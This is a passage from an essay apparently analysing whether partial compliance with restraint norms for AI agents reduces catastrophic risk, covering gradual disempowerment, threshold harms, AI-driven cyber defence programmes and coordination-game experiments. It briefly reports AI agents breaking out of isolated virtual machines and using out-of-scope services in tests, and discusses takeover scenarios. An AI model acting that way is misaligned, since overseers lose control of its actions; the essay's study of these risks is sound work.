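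Activity can also move from one target to another. In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Requests from an AI agent count towards its user's limit. But the limit applies to each project separately, and GitHub acknowledges that it does not stop someone from opening requests across hundreds of projects. A project that adopts the limit protects itself, but some of the unwanted requests may go to projects that have not adopted it. Measuring the benefit only where people comply would miss this shift.

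### A slow route to catastrophe

Wasted bandwidth and tired maintainers are far from a catastrophe, but the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that small harms could lead to one. By existential risk she means a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes such an outcome, for example a superintelligence seizing the resources people need. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

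Under the decisive hypothesis, a single AI system reaches into every part of society and the damage accelerates at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disturb a part of society, such as elections or financial markets. Over time, these disturbances spread and make one another worse, and society becomes less able to repair itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices are easy to hack. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. A society without these problems might have recovered, but in this one, already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Riots and wars follow.

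Under the decisive hypothesis, persuading most deployers to comply does little as long as one of the others can build or release the superintelligence. Partial compliance still does some good under the accumulative hypothesis, because it leaves society with fewer disruptions to absorb. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation of harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

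The comparison does not establish that harm falls in proportion to compliance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents. If each disruption makes the others worse, total harm might grow with the square of the number of agents, and halving that number would remove 75% of the harm. Other harms may level off. For example, once people distrust everything they read, more false articles do little further damage. If harm grew with the square root of the number of agents, halving the number would remove only 29%. Partial compliance therefore prevents more than a proportional share of the harm when harms amplify one another, and less when they level off.

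The sociological objection to such scenarios is that people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse, and that she describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protests, political conflict and changes of attitude to redirect events. The open-source projects give him some support, since many maintainers responded to unwanted code with limits, labels and rules within a year or so. But his complaint is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and doubts only that they would keep up with the damage. Maintainers also had the advantage of being able to see and reject each bad request.

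### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that would be harder to see and to reject. It first explains why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. For example, about 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

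The process starts when AI becomes cheaper or better than human workers in one job after another. Firms that insist on employing people lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less money to influence what the economy produces. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens, like governments that live on oil revenue today. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

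Losses of human influence in one area cause losses in others. Firms that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on it just as it stops needing them. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may not even be able to get food and shelter.

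The harm from shifting work and decision-making from people to AI can add up without any AI system disobeying anyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the same point about systemic risks in general, which can arise even when each system does what its owner wants. This is a serious problem for restraint norms, because an agent that does a shop's accounts by Friday, within budget, and then stops has still replaced a bookkeeper, just as one with an open-ended goal would. Even universal compliance with a norm of limited ambition would therefore slow the shift only where open-ended goals drive it.

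A norm could instead limit how much deployers hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such rules, including human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets. But they warn that these limits work much less well unless most countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

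In effect, they warn of leakage that grows over time. Suppose compliant and defecting countries start with equal economies, and the compliant ones grow by 2% a year while the others grow by 8%. After 20 years, the defectors have 76% of the combined economy, although no country has changed its policy. Compliance that protected half of the economy at first now protects less than a quarter of it. The harm in any given year may be the sum of each country's contribution, but competition makes high compliance necessary over the longer run.

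The argument relies on incentives and historical parallels, and nobody has measured how fast the process would go. The early steps, in which firms adopt AI under competitive pressure, are easy to believe. The later ones require voters and governments to allow their influence to shrink while they still have the power to prevent it, and Jedlička's objection seems strongest here. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not notice in time, because the economy could be growing rapidly while their influence shrinks.

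### Harm with a tipping point

Kasirzadeh's collapse is an example of threshold harm, which stays small until some total is passed and then becomes large. Suppose a thousand unrestrained agents use a public system for booking medical appointments. Each adds one unit of load, which costs the system $1,000 a year. If the load exceeds 400 units, the system breaks down, which costs $50 million. The third column of the table gives the yearly cost if everyone knows the limit is 400 units. The last column gives the expected cost if the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units.

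| Compliance | Load | Cost if the limit is 400 | Expected cost if nobody knows the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | $51.0 million | $51.0 million |
| 50% | 500 | $50.5 million | $25.5 million |
| 59.9% | 401 | $50.4 million | $20.5 million |
| 60% | 400 | $0.4 million | $20.4 million |
| 90% | 100 | $0.1 million | $5.1 million |

With a known limit, the first 599 deployers to comply save $1,000 each, the 600th saves just over $50 million, and each one after that saves $1,000 again. Compliance by half the deployers therefore saves comparatively little, and universal compliance saves only slightly more than 60% compliance. At exactly 60%, though, the system breaks down if any one of the 600 stops complying, so each of them matters as much as the least careful member of a weakest-link group.

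Leakage makes it much harder to stay under the limit. If defectors pick up 40% of the activity that others give up, 600 compliers reduce the load to 640 units, well above the limit. Even 999 compliers would reduce it only to 400.6, still slightly too high, assuming the last defector could run that many agents. Keeping a harm that adds up below a threshold can therefore require universal compliance if enough of the activity leaks.

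When nobody knows the limit, the sudden drop disappears. Each unit of load removed lowers the chance of a breakdown by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $50,000 on average, so every complier saves an expected $51,000. Harm is again proportional to the number of defectors, even though the underlying system has a sharp limit. In general, the expected saving from removing one unit is

h + L × f(A)

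where h is the ordinary harm per unit, L is the loss from a breakdown and f(A) is the probability that the limit lies at the current load. If experts could narrow the limit to between 300 and 500 units, each complier within that range would save about $251,000, and those outside it would save only $1,000.

Early compliers have a better reason to act when the limit is unknown, but 60% compliance no longer guarantees safety. Compliance at that level kept the system safe when the limit was known to be 400; now there is a 40% chance of breakdown. Deployers who would have cooperated to stay just below a known limit may be less willing to cooperate when they cannot tell whether their effort will make a difference. Economists have also studied this problem in laboratory experiments.

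Past experience narrows the range somewhat. If the system has run at 500 units for years, the limit is probably higher, and the greater danger is further growth. But limits can change. The Wikimedia Foundation built its servers to withstand sudden surges of human readers, such as the one after a new pope was announced in May 2025. The Signpost's reprint explains that constant bot traffic leaves less room for these surges. The site can therefore tolerate far fewer bots on some days than on others, and each reduction in bot traffic makes trouble less likely on the worst days. Kasirzadeh leaves it to further research to locate the much larger thresholds that could matter to civilization, and Kulveit and colleagues list their location among the open questions.

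Some damage, such as lost trust, also remains from one year to the next. Suppose a thousand defectors add 10 units of damage a year and society collapses once the total passes 80. If nothing repairs the damage, it reaches 80 after eight years, or after 16 years if half of the defectors comply instead. Now suppose society repairs a tenth of the damage each year. With a thousand defectors, the total would level off at 100, so it still passes 80, after about 16 years. With 500 defectors, it levels off at 50 and society never collapses. With enough repair, partial compliance can therefore prevent a collapse that it would otherwise only delay.

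This depends on the repair continuing at the same rate, and Kasirzadeh worries that accumulated damage would weaken it. If society repaired only a twentieth of the damage each year, 500 defectors would cause the collapse after about 32 years. Greater compliance after that point might not help, because society cannot recover from the collapse she describes.

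## Can a few strong defenders make up for defectors?

If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country could save everybody by deflecting it, even if the others did nothing. Restraint can't follow this best-shot rule, where the single best effort protects everyone. But someone who found a dependable way to control agents, or to stop the dangerous ones, might protect people even from deployers whom no restraint norm will ever persuade.

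### Discoveries spread more easily than protection

Knowledge comes closest to the asteroid case. Once one laboratory has worked out how to check that an agent will keep to its limits, nobody else has to repeat the research. But the method makes a defector's agents safer only if the defector uses it, so it matters how much it adds to the cost of development. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the interviewer, Wiblin, says that Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks developers can get large safety benefits at very little extra cost, and that other companies will adopt measures that cheap. Karnofsky has also written that even if safe systems took only about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

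Software fixes have the same two parts. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm it and write a patch, which only needs to happen once. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. One patch repairs the library, but each device stays exposed until someone updates it. A browser that updates itself is much closer to the asteroid case, because its maker can write a fix and deliver it to millions of people without any of them having to act.

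Suppose a perfect patch exists and 950 of 1,000 hospitals install it. An attacker who picks a hospital at random will fail 95% of the time, but one who scans for the flaw first will target one of the 50 unpatched hospitals. If losing one hospital's systems were enough for a catastrophe, the patch would have done almost nothing to prevent it. Discovering the patch would be a best-shot problem, but getting hospitals to install it would be a weakest-link problem. If a catastrophe required half the hospitals to fail at once, patching 95% of them would be more than enough.

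Self-spreading malicious code falls in between. If each infected computer would infect R others when none are patched, the spread dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of computers are patched. That threshold is 75% when R is 4 and 95% when R is 20.

### Stopping attempts instead of persuading defectors

Defence lowers q, the yearly danger from a single defector. If defenders stop a share s of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, q falls to q(1 − s), and the risk curve becomes

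risk = 1 − (1 − q(1 − s))^(N(1 − c))

With ten defectors and q at 1%, the risk is 9.6%. If defenders stop 90% of attempts, the risk falls to about 1%, the same as if nine of the ten defectors complied.

The next table shows how good the defence must be to keep the yearly risk from a thousand deployers at or below 5%, again with q at 1%.

| Compliance | Defectors | Share of attempts that defenders must stop |
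|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 99.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 94.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 49% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0% |

Mediocre defence is therefore enough only where compliance is already high. If nobody complies, defenders can afford to miss about one attempt in 195.

Ordinary security figures are a poor guide to s because an agent can try again. A filter that blocks 99% of tries has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent tries. So s has to cover everything a defector's agents try during the year.

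Defences can also fail all at once. Suppose s is 90% because one widely used defence stops every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth. With a thousand defectors, the risk is then 10%, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent chance of getting through. But halving the number of defectors would hardly lower that 10%, as with a flaw that all agents share.

### Why the defenders might win

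Karnofsky compares the development of powerful AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. Cautious developers who move too fast may set one off themselves, but if they stop, less careful developers will probably end up with the more powerful systems. He hopes that the cautious developers will together always have enough power to contain the rest, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous AI or by preventing that AI from causing a catastrophe.

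Karnofsky expects the cautious developers' own AI to do much of this work. It could speed up safety research, produce evidence of danger that persuades others to slow down, watch for risky projects and repair software before attackers reach it. Competition from safe systems of similar ability would also make it harder for dangerous systems to make money or gain allies, which is close to the idea behind strategy-stealing. He thinks developers should wait until their AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently.

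One obvious difficulty is that each developer judges its own caution, and Karnofsky admits that a company will easily convince itself that its systems are safer than its rivals' and that it should go ahead. He is also not very confident of success. *Success without dignity*, his sketch of how people might avoid disaster without exceptional caution, treats danger as likely by default, and he told Wiblin that if developers stayed reckless, the odds of a good outcome would be about even.

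Drexler starts from the premise that some deployers will misuse AI however well it behaves. Since no alignment method can remove these people, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* concludes that "stable AI safety requires stable defense". This is a good reason to develop defensive technology first where there is a choice. A better lock or a faster vaccine helps protect against both careless and malicious deployers, and nobody has to identify those deployers beforehand.

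Defenders have some advantages in software. Developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. Defenders may also be able to use up the supply of serious flaws if different AI models tend to find the same ones, because each patch then removes a flaw that an attacker would have found. Anthropic sees this overlap growing, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) gives it as one reason for the company's new disclosure deadline.

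Searches for flaws in Firefox suggest that the supply of undiscovered flaws will last for some time. Mozilla, its developer, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's newest security model found another 81 that Mozilla rated high-severity. The earlier searches may have been incomplete, or each stronger model may be able to find flaws that weaker ones cannot. Either way, defenders will have to repeat the search whenever attackers get a better model.

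### What early access achieved in 2026

Two programmes put the case for defence into practice by giving approved defenders early or less restricted access to strong models, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, and OpenAI followed with Daybreak on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the less restricted specialist model for approved users completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the ordinary model completed 1.5%.

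Finding software flaws has become cheap. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

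Fixing them is much slower. The counts below come from OpenAI's *Daybreak*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) and a blog post by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| What the count covers | Source | Found | Fixed | Share fixed |
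|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on 65 open-source projects | OpenAI | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |
| Anthropic's work on 680 open-source projects | EconoTimes | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic together | Punto Informatico | about 135,000 | over 9,300 | about 7% |
| Anthropic's public ledger | VulnCheck | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The rows count different things, so these shares aren't a ranking. The 458 are patches that maintainers accepted, while the 37,966 include thousands of findings that no person has yet checked. The Glasswing total comes from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) made a far larger claim in June. It says that software had classed over 500,000 of its scanning tool's findings as fixed,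 but human reviewers had marked only about 70,000 as fixed.

Some of the unfixed flaws matter little. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

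Even so, maintainers are the bottleneck. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. OpenAI cites research on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. A few strong defenders can find flaws for everyone, but protection then depends on several thousand small teams to patch them.

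None of these figures measures s. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the other 440 before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have been interested in them. Estimating s would require counting the attacks that would have succeeded without the programmes, which nobody has done. There are only isolated successes, such as when Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

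### Attackers have the same tools

A model that can find a flaw can often exploit it too. In *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Kumari describes an internal Anthropic model that linked several Chrome flaws so that just loading a web page could start a program on the visitor's computer. Google patched the 62 flaws it catalogued from Anthropic's Chrome reports, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited them.

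The outcome then depends on speed. Suppose an attacker rediscovers a given flaw after T days on average, with the same chance every day. The probability of rediscovery within w days is

1 − e^(−w/T)

If T is 180 days, an attacker has a 39% chance of finding a flaw that stays open for 90 days. If better models cut T to 60 days, the chance rises to 78%. Fixing the flaw in 30 days brings it back to 39%, so repair has to speed up by the same factor as discovery to keep the risk from rising.

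Anthropic is trying to force this speed by publishing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, starting in January 2027. But a shorter deadline doesn't ensure that anyone writes a patch, and when the company announced the change, it was already holding serious reports older than 90 days. Publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed may help attackers more than users.

The defenders' head start also seems short. Two models that came out about a month apart, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, averaged 71.4% and 68.6% on expert-level hacking tasks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a difference within the margin of error. Both developers restricted access, but a rival could end the defenders' advantage by releasing an equally strong model without safeguards. A short head start is a serious problem for software that takes months to patch, but less so for a browser that can update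 itself in days.

### Why biology may be harder

Success against hackers would be little evidence that a few strong defenders could protect people from engineered diseases. Designing a vaccine is best-shot work, but protecting people with it isn't, because that also takes factories, transport and people willing to take it.

A disease also spreads while defenders prepare. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, 100 cases would become about 105 million in 60 days. Even if AI designed a perfect vaccine on the first day, the vaccine would come too late for many people unless production took only weeks.

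Some defences work even if nobody has identified the disease. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would slow many infections, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences. Screening DNA orders is attractive because it relies on a fairly small number of companies rather than on everyone with an AI agent. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so its effectiveness depends largely on the least careful supplier.

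### Do defenders need unrestrained agents?

Defenders who must search for any possible attack may need agents that the restraint norm would forbid. OpenAI's figures seem to support this. Its ordinary model refused nearly all the advanced requests, and even on Daybreak Blue, the tier it recommends for most defenders, the completion rate was only 2.0%. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that this tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

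But a defender can let an agent use dangerous techniques without giving it an open-ended goal. For example, the defender can tell the agent to attack one copy of one program until Friday and then report. "Keep this network safe" has no natural end, but a deployer can divide it into shifts, each with its own budget and a person who reviews the results. Drexler's way of dividing large projects among specialised agents would suit this work. He accepts that testing defences well will require highly capable AI that looks for ways to cause destruction and gain power, but he would confine it to simulated war games.

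Confinement is less reassuring after the escapes of summer 2026. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines. However, GPT-6 Cyber stays within its permitted scope more reliably than its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests with a tempting but out-of-scope service, it avoided the service 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. With safety instructions, it avoided the service every time. At the 0.07% failure rate without those instructions, a thousand such temptations would still have about a 50% chance of producing at least one violation.

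Defenders can therefore add risk as well as remove it. Suppose M defenders run dangerous agents, each with a yearly probability d of causing a catastrophe. With D defectors, the defence is worthwhile only if

M × d < D × q × s

With ten defectors, q at 1% and s at 90%, the right-hand side is 0.09. If a thousand defenders each carry a risk of 0.01%, the left-hand side is 0.1, so the total risk rises from 9.6% to 10.4%. If 50 defenders could stop the same share of attempts, the total would fall to 1.5%. This difference favours giving the least restricted models to a small group, which is roughly what both companies do. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful.

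### A defender strong enough to be a danger

A small group with the best models may itself become a threat. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* imagines AI that invents, within a few years, technologies that would otherwise have arrived in 2050. Whoever controlled it, or the AI itself, could have overwhelming military force, with nobody left who could defend against it. Karnofsky's own account allows for governments using cyberattacks or even military force against dangerous AI projects, and a government that could do this reliably could also use that power for other ends.

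The programmes of 2026 are far from that, but they already give private companies a say in who counts as a defender. Anthropic works with the US government to vet every member of its least restricted tier, which covers tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Operators in countries on bad terms with Washington may reasonably doubt they will get equal protection.

OpenAI argues that a few organisations should not hold all the strongest defensive tools. Spreading the tools more widely would make abuse by one defender less decisive, but it would also increase M and the chance that a defender makes a mistake. Sharing the results more widely than the tools would partly avoid this problem. A patch protects its users without giving them the model that found the flaw, although a skilled attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the patch.

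### Where the burden goes

Defence loosens the compliance requirement when its provider can act on everyone's behalf. A cloud company that repairs its own servers protects all its customers, whether or not they have heard of the flaw. If such defences stopped 95% of attempts, 90% compliance among a thousand deployers would keep the risk just under 5%, compared with the 99.5% compliance needed without them.

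When people have to install the protection themselves, the requirement moves from deployers to users. This may be an improvement, because a hospital that installs a patch protects itself, whereas a deployer who accepts limits mostly protects others. But there may be millions of users, and many won't know which software their devices contain. Anthropic expects its 30-day deadline to fail for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols, where a repair means changing the specification. Some of the most important systems will therefore be among the last to get protection.

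Good defences may also weaken the norm. If deployers relax because defenders stop 90% of attempts, and compliance slips from 99% to 90%, the risk rises from 1% to 9.5%, almost what it was without any defence. If attackers then obtained a better model and s fell to 50%, the risk would reach 39%, and most of the hundred defectors would have to start complying again in the time it takes to release a model.

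## How close to universal can compliance get?

Where no law applies, a deployer follows a restraint norm only if doing so seems worthwhile. Under the weakest-link rule, that depends on whether it trusts others to comply, because one careless participant can waste everyone else's effort. Economists have studied how much people trust each other in such situations by paying volunteers, usually students, to play games in which the lowest contribution affects what the whole group earns.

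Harrison and Hirshleifer compared the weakest-link, summation and best-shot rules in groups of two. When players moved one after the other, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. When both players submitted sealed bids at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Sealed bids are probably the better model for deployers, who can't see what instructions others give their agents.

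### Why large groups unravel

Pairs are also much smaller than any population of deployers. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the students learned the group's minimum and played again.

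Everyone does best when all choose effort level 7, and nobody can gain by switching alone. But *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free. This time 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% had chosen it by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

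The students clearly understood the game and wanted the better outcome, but they stopped trying for it once trying became expensive and they had to rely on 13 or more other people. A limit that costs deployers nothing, such as a stopping point that an agent sets by default, should therefore last much better than one that costs them income.

Pairs who stayed together did far better with the same payoffs, and 90% of their members reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend. Small groups therefore seem to help most when their members expect to deal with one another again.

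A simple calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns a certain $0.70, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if anyone doesn't. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose it exceeds 50%. In a pair, the other player need only be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 would need to be about 95.5% likely to choose it, assuming they decide independently. Among a thousand deployers with the same payoffs, the figure would be 99.93%.

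Crawford attributes the contrast to how many people one person's lapse affects. He simplifies the game to two levels of effort. If people meet in random pairs and more than half choose high effort, high effort has the higher average payoff, so more people adopt it. If the whole population plays a single game together, one person choosing low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone.

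For AI agents, this suggests that the kind of harm affects whether a voluntary norm can spread. If a careless agent harms only the people who deal with it, careful deployers can still benefit from dealing with one another, but if it can harm everyone, careful deployers get the full benefit only when nobody is careless.

Large groups can sometimes coordinate. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in laboratories and outside them. Lower effort costs, better rewards for success and talking beforehand all helped. In one experiment, groups kept up high effort while growing by one person at a time, if trust had time to build and newcomers knew the group's history. A restraint norm might grow this way, starting with a few large firms, but this would be difficult if thousands of new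 deployers arrived every month.

Their conclusion seems too optimistic for restraint norms. They show that experimenters have many ways to make coordination succeed, but not that a scattered population of deployers would use them. They also admit that this research has paid little attention to whether its results hold outside experiments.

### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

Van Huyck and colleagues told their students exactly what each level of effort would earn. Deployers lack this information because nobody knows how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this problem with 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten.

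Each student had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student gave up cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every token given earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. The group's total had to reach the threshold under the summation rule, while every member's contribution had to reach it under the weakest-link rule.

Some groups knew the threshold, which was 15 tokens from each member under weakest-link or 150 in total under summation. For others, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 each, or from 100 to 200 in total. The students first decided without contact, then again in new groups after everyone had announced a nonbinding pledge. The table gives the average chance that a group reached the threshold.

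| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link | Unknown | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation | Unknown | 37% | 50% |

Under weakest-link, success fell sharply when groups didn't know the threshold. Even when the threshold could only be 14, 15 or 16, the chance of success with pledges was 46%. Under summation, the differences between known and unknown thresholds were small enough to be due to chance. Each row is based on only ten groups, so the percentages are rough.

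If students were selfish, we would expect almost the opposite. Under summation with an unknown threshold, one more token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point within the uncertain range. That is worth about €0.15 to the giver, who also gets €0.05 back, but the token costs €0.50, so a selfish student would keep it. Under weakest-link, if all ten members are giving the same amount within the uncertain range, a student who gives one token less saves €0.50 but lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points, an expected loss of about €1.36. Selfish students could therefore sustain cooperation under weakest-link, as long as each expected the others to cooperate. Carlsson and colleagues think the students mostly didn't because they doubted each other.

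The average student gave about as much with an unknown threshold as with a known one. But under weakest-link with pledges, the share who gave fewer than 15 tokens rose from 1% to 17%, and 5% gave nothing. If 5% of people give nothing, a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. In four of the ten groups, someone gave less than the lowest possible threshold, which made failure certain. Under summation, even more students gave fewer than 15 tokens (32%), but a quarter gave all 20 and could partly make up for them.

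Even the best compliance rate in the table would be too low for a large population. With a known threshold and pledges, 99% of students under weakest-link rules gave enough, and nine out of ten groups succeeded. If each participant independently has a 99% chance of doing enough, a group of ten succeeds 90% of the time, a group of a hundred 37% of the time, and a group of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts.

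Pledges helped because most students roughly kept them. Under weakest-link rules, 77% gave exactly what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, and 51% did so when they didn't. In earlier summation experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, however, an unknown threshold cut the success rate from 80% to 7%, and participants gave only about half of what they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg's participants had played five practice rounds, in which they may have learned not to trust one another's promises. Carlsson and colleagues gave their students no practice rounds, but say they can't be sure this explains the difference. If it does, deployers may be more like Barrett and Dannenberg's participants, because deployers will have years to find out who breaks promises.

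### Why firms and states may behave differently

The percentages from these games don't carry over to firms and states. Van Huyck and colleagues paid players between $5.74 and $35.30 for a typical two-hour session. A firm that restrains its agents might lose a market, and a state might fear for its security. Larger stakes could make them more careful about catastrophe or more tempted to defect.

All the students also wanted their group to succeed, and all faced the same payoffs. Carlsson and colleagues note that differences between participants are a further obstacle under summation, and that under weakest-link these differences might make side payments necessary even when the threshold is known. Deployers differ far more than the students did. Some earn a great deal from open-ended agents, and a few may want to do harm. An experiment with well-meaning students cannot estimate how many malicious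 deployers would comply.

Firms and states can also sign contracts, pay for inspections, sue one another or impose sanctions, none of which the students could do. These tools might produce much higher compliance than a pledge on a screen. The effect of group size still seems likely to carry over, because it follows largely from the arithmetic of needing many people to act at once.

### Promises that depend on what others do

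A deployer who doubts the others' commitment can promise to match their effort. In a weakest-link game, the best reply is to match the lowest contributor, up to the level where more effort is no longer worthwhile. This is why the bank matched the shop when they shared a payment system.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) analyzes what happens when people can make such promises binding in advance. Each participant pays a deposit and submits a rule that specifies how much to contribute for any set of contributions by the others. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change after launch, searches for contributions that fit all the rules at once and then spends the deposits accordingly.

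Suppose five deployers can each contribute up to 10 units of effort, and each commits to match the lowest contribution among the other four. If everyone contributes 10, all five commitments are met. They are also met if everyone contributes the same lower amount, but the program can start at 10 and work down until it finds a level that meets every commitment. Nobody has to fear being the only careful one, because no deployer has to contribute more than the lowest amount among the others. If the fifth deployer instead commits to contribute 2 regardless of what the others do, the highest level that meets every commitment is 2 for everyone.

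For summation goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest that each person instead match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose three people are ready to give 10 each, and one of them decides to give nothing. Each of the remaining two now sees an average of 5 and drops to 5. The average then falls to 2.5, so they drop to 2, then to 1 and finally to nothing. The free-rider ends up with no public good to enjoy, and so has a reason to contribute in the first place.

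These mathematical results are about people who understand the rules, and would be hard to apply to restraint. A program can check whether money has arrived, but an inspector would have to check whether an agent's instructions contain the words "then stop", and everyone would have to trust the inspector's report.

Matching the lowest contributor can also be dangerous when safety is probabilistic. Suppose each of a thousand deployers would add an independent 1% yearly chance of catastrophe by defecting. One defector creates a 1% risk, but if the other 999 keep a promise to match that defector, the risk rises to 99.996%. Few people would believe such a threat. A promise to comply once 900 others have signed would be safer, because early signers would know they will not have to comply alone, and one holdout would not release everyone else.

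A change in Anthropic's safety policy shows how a developer's restraint can come to depend on its competitors. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

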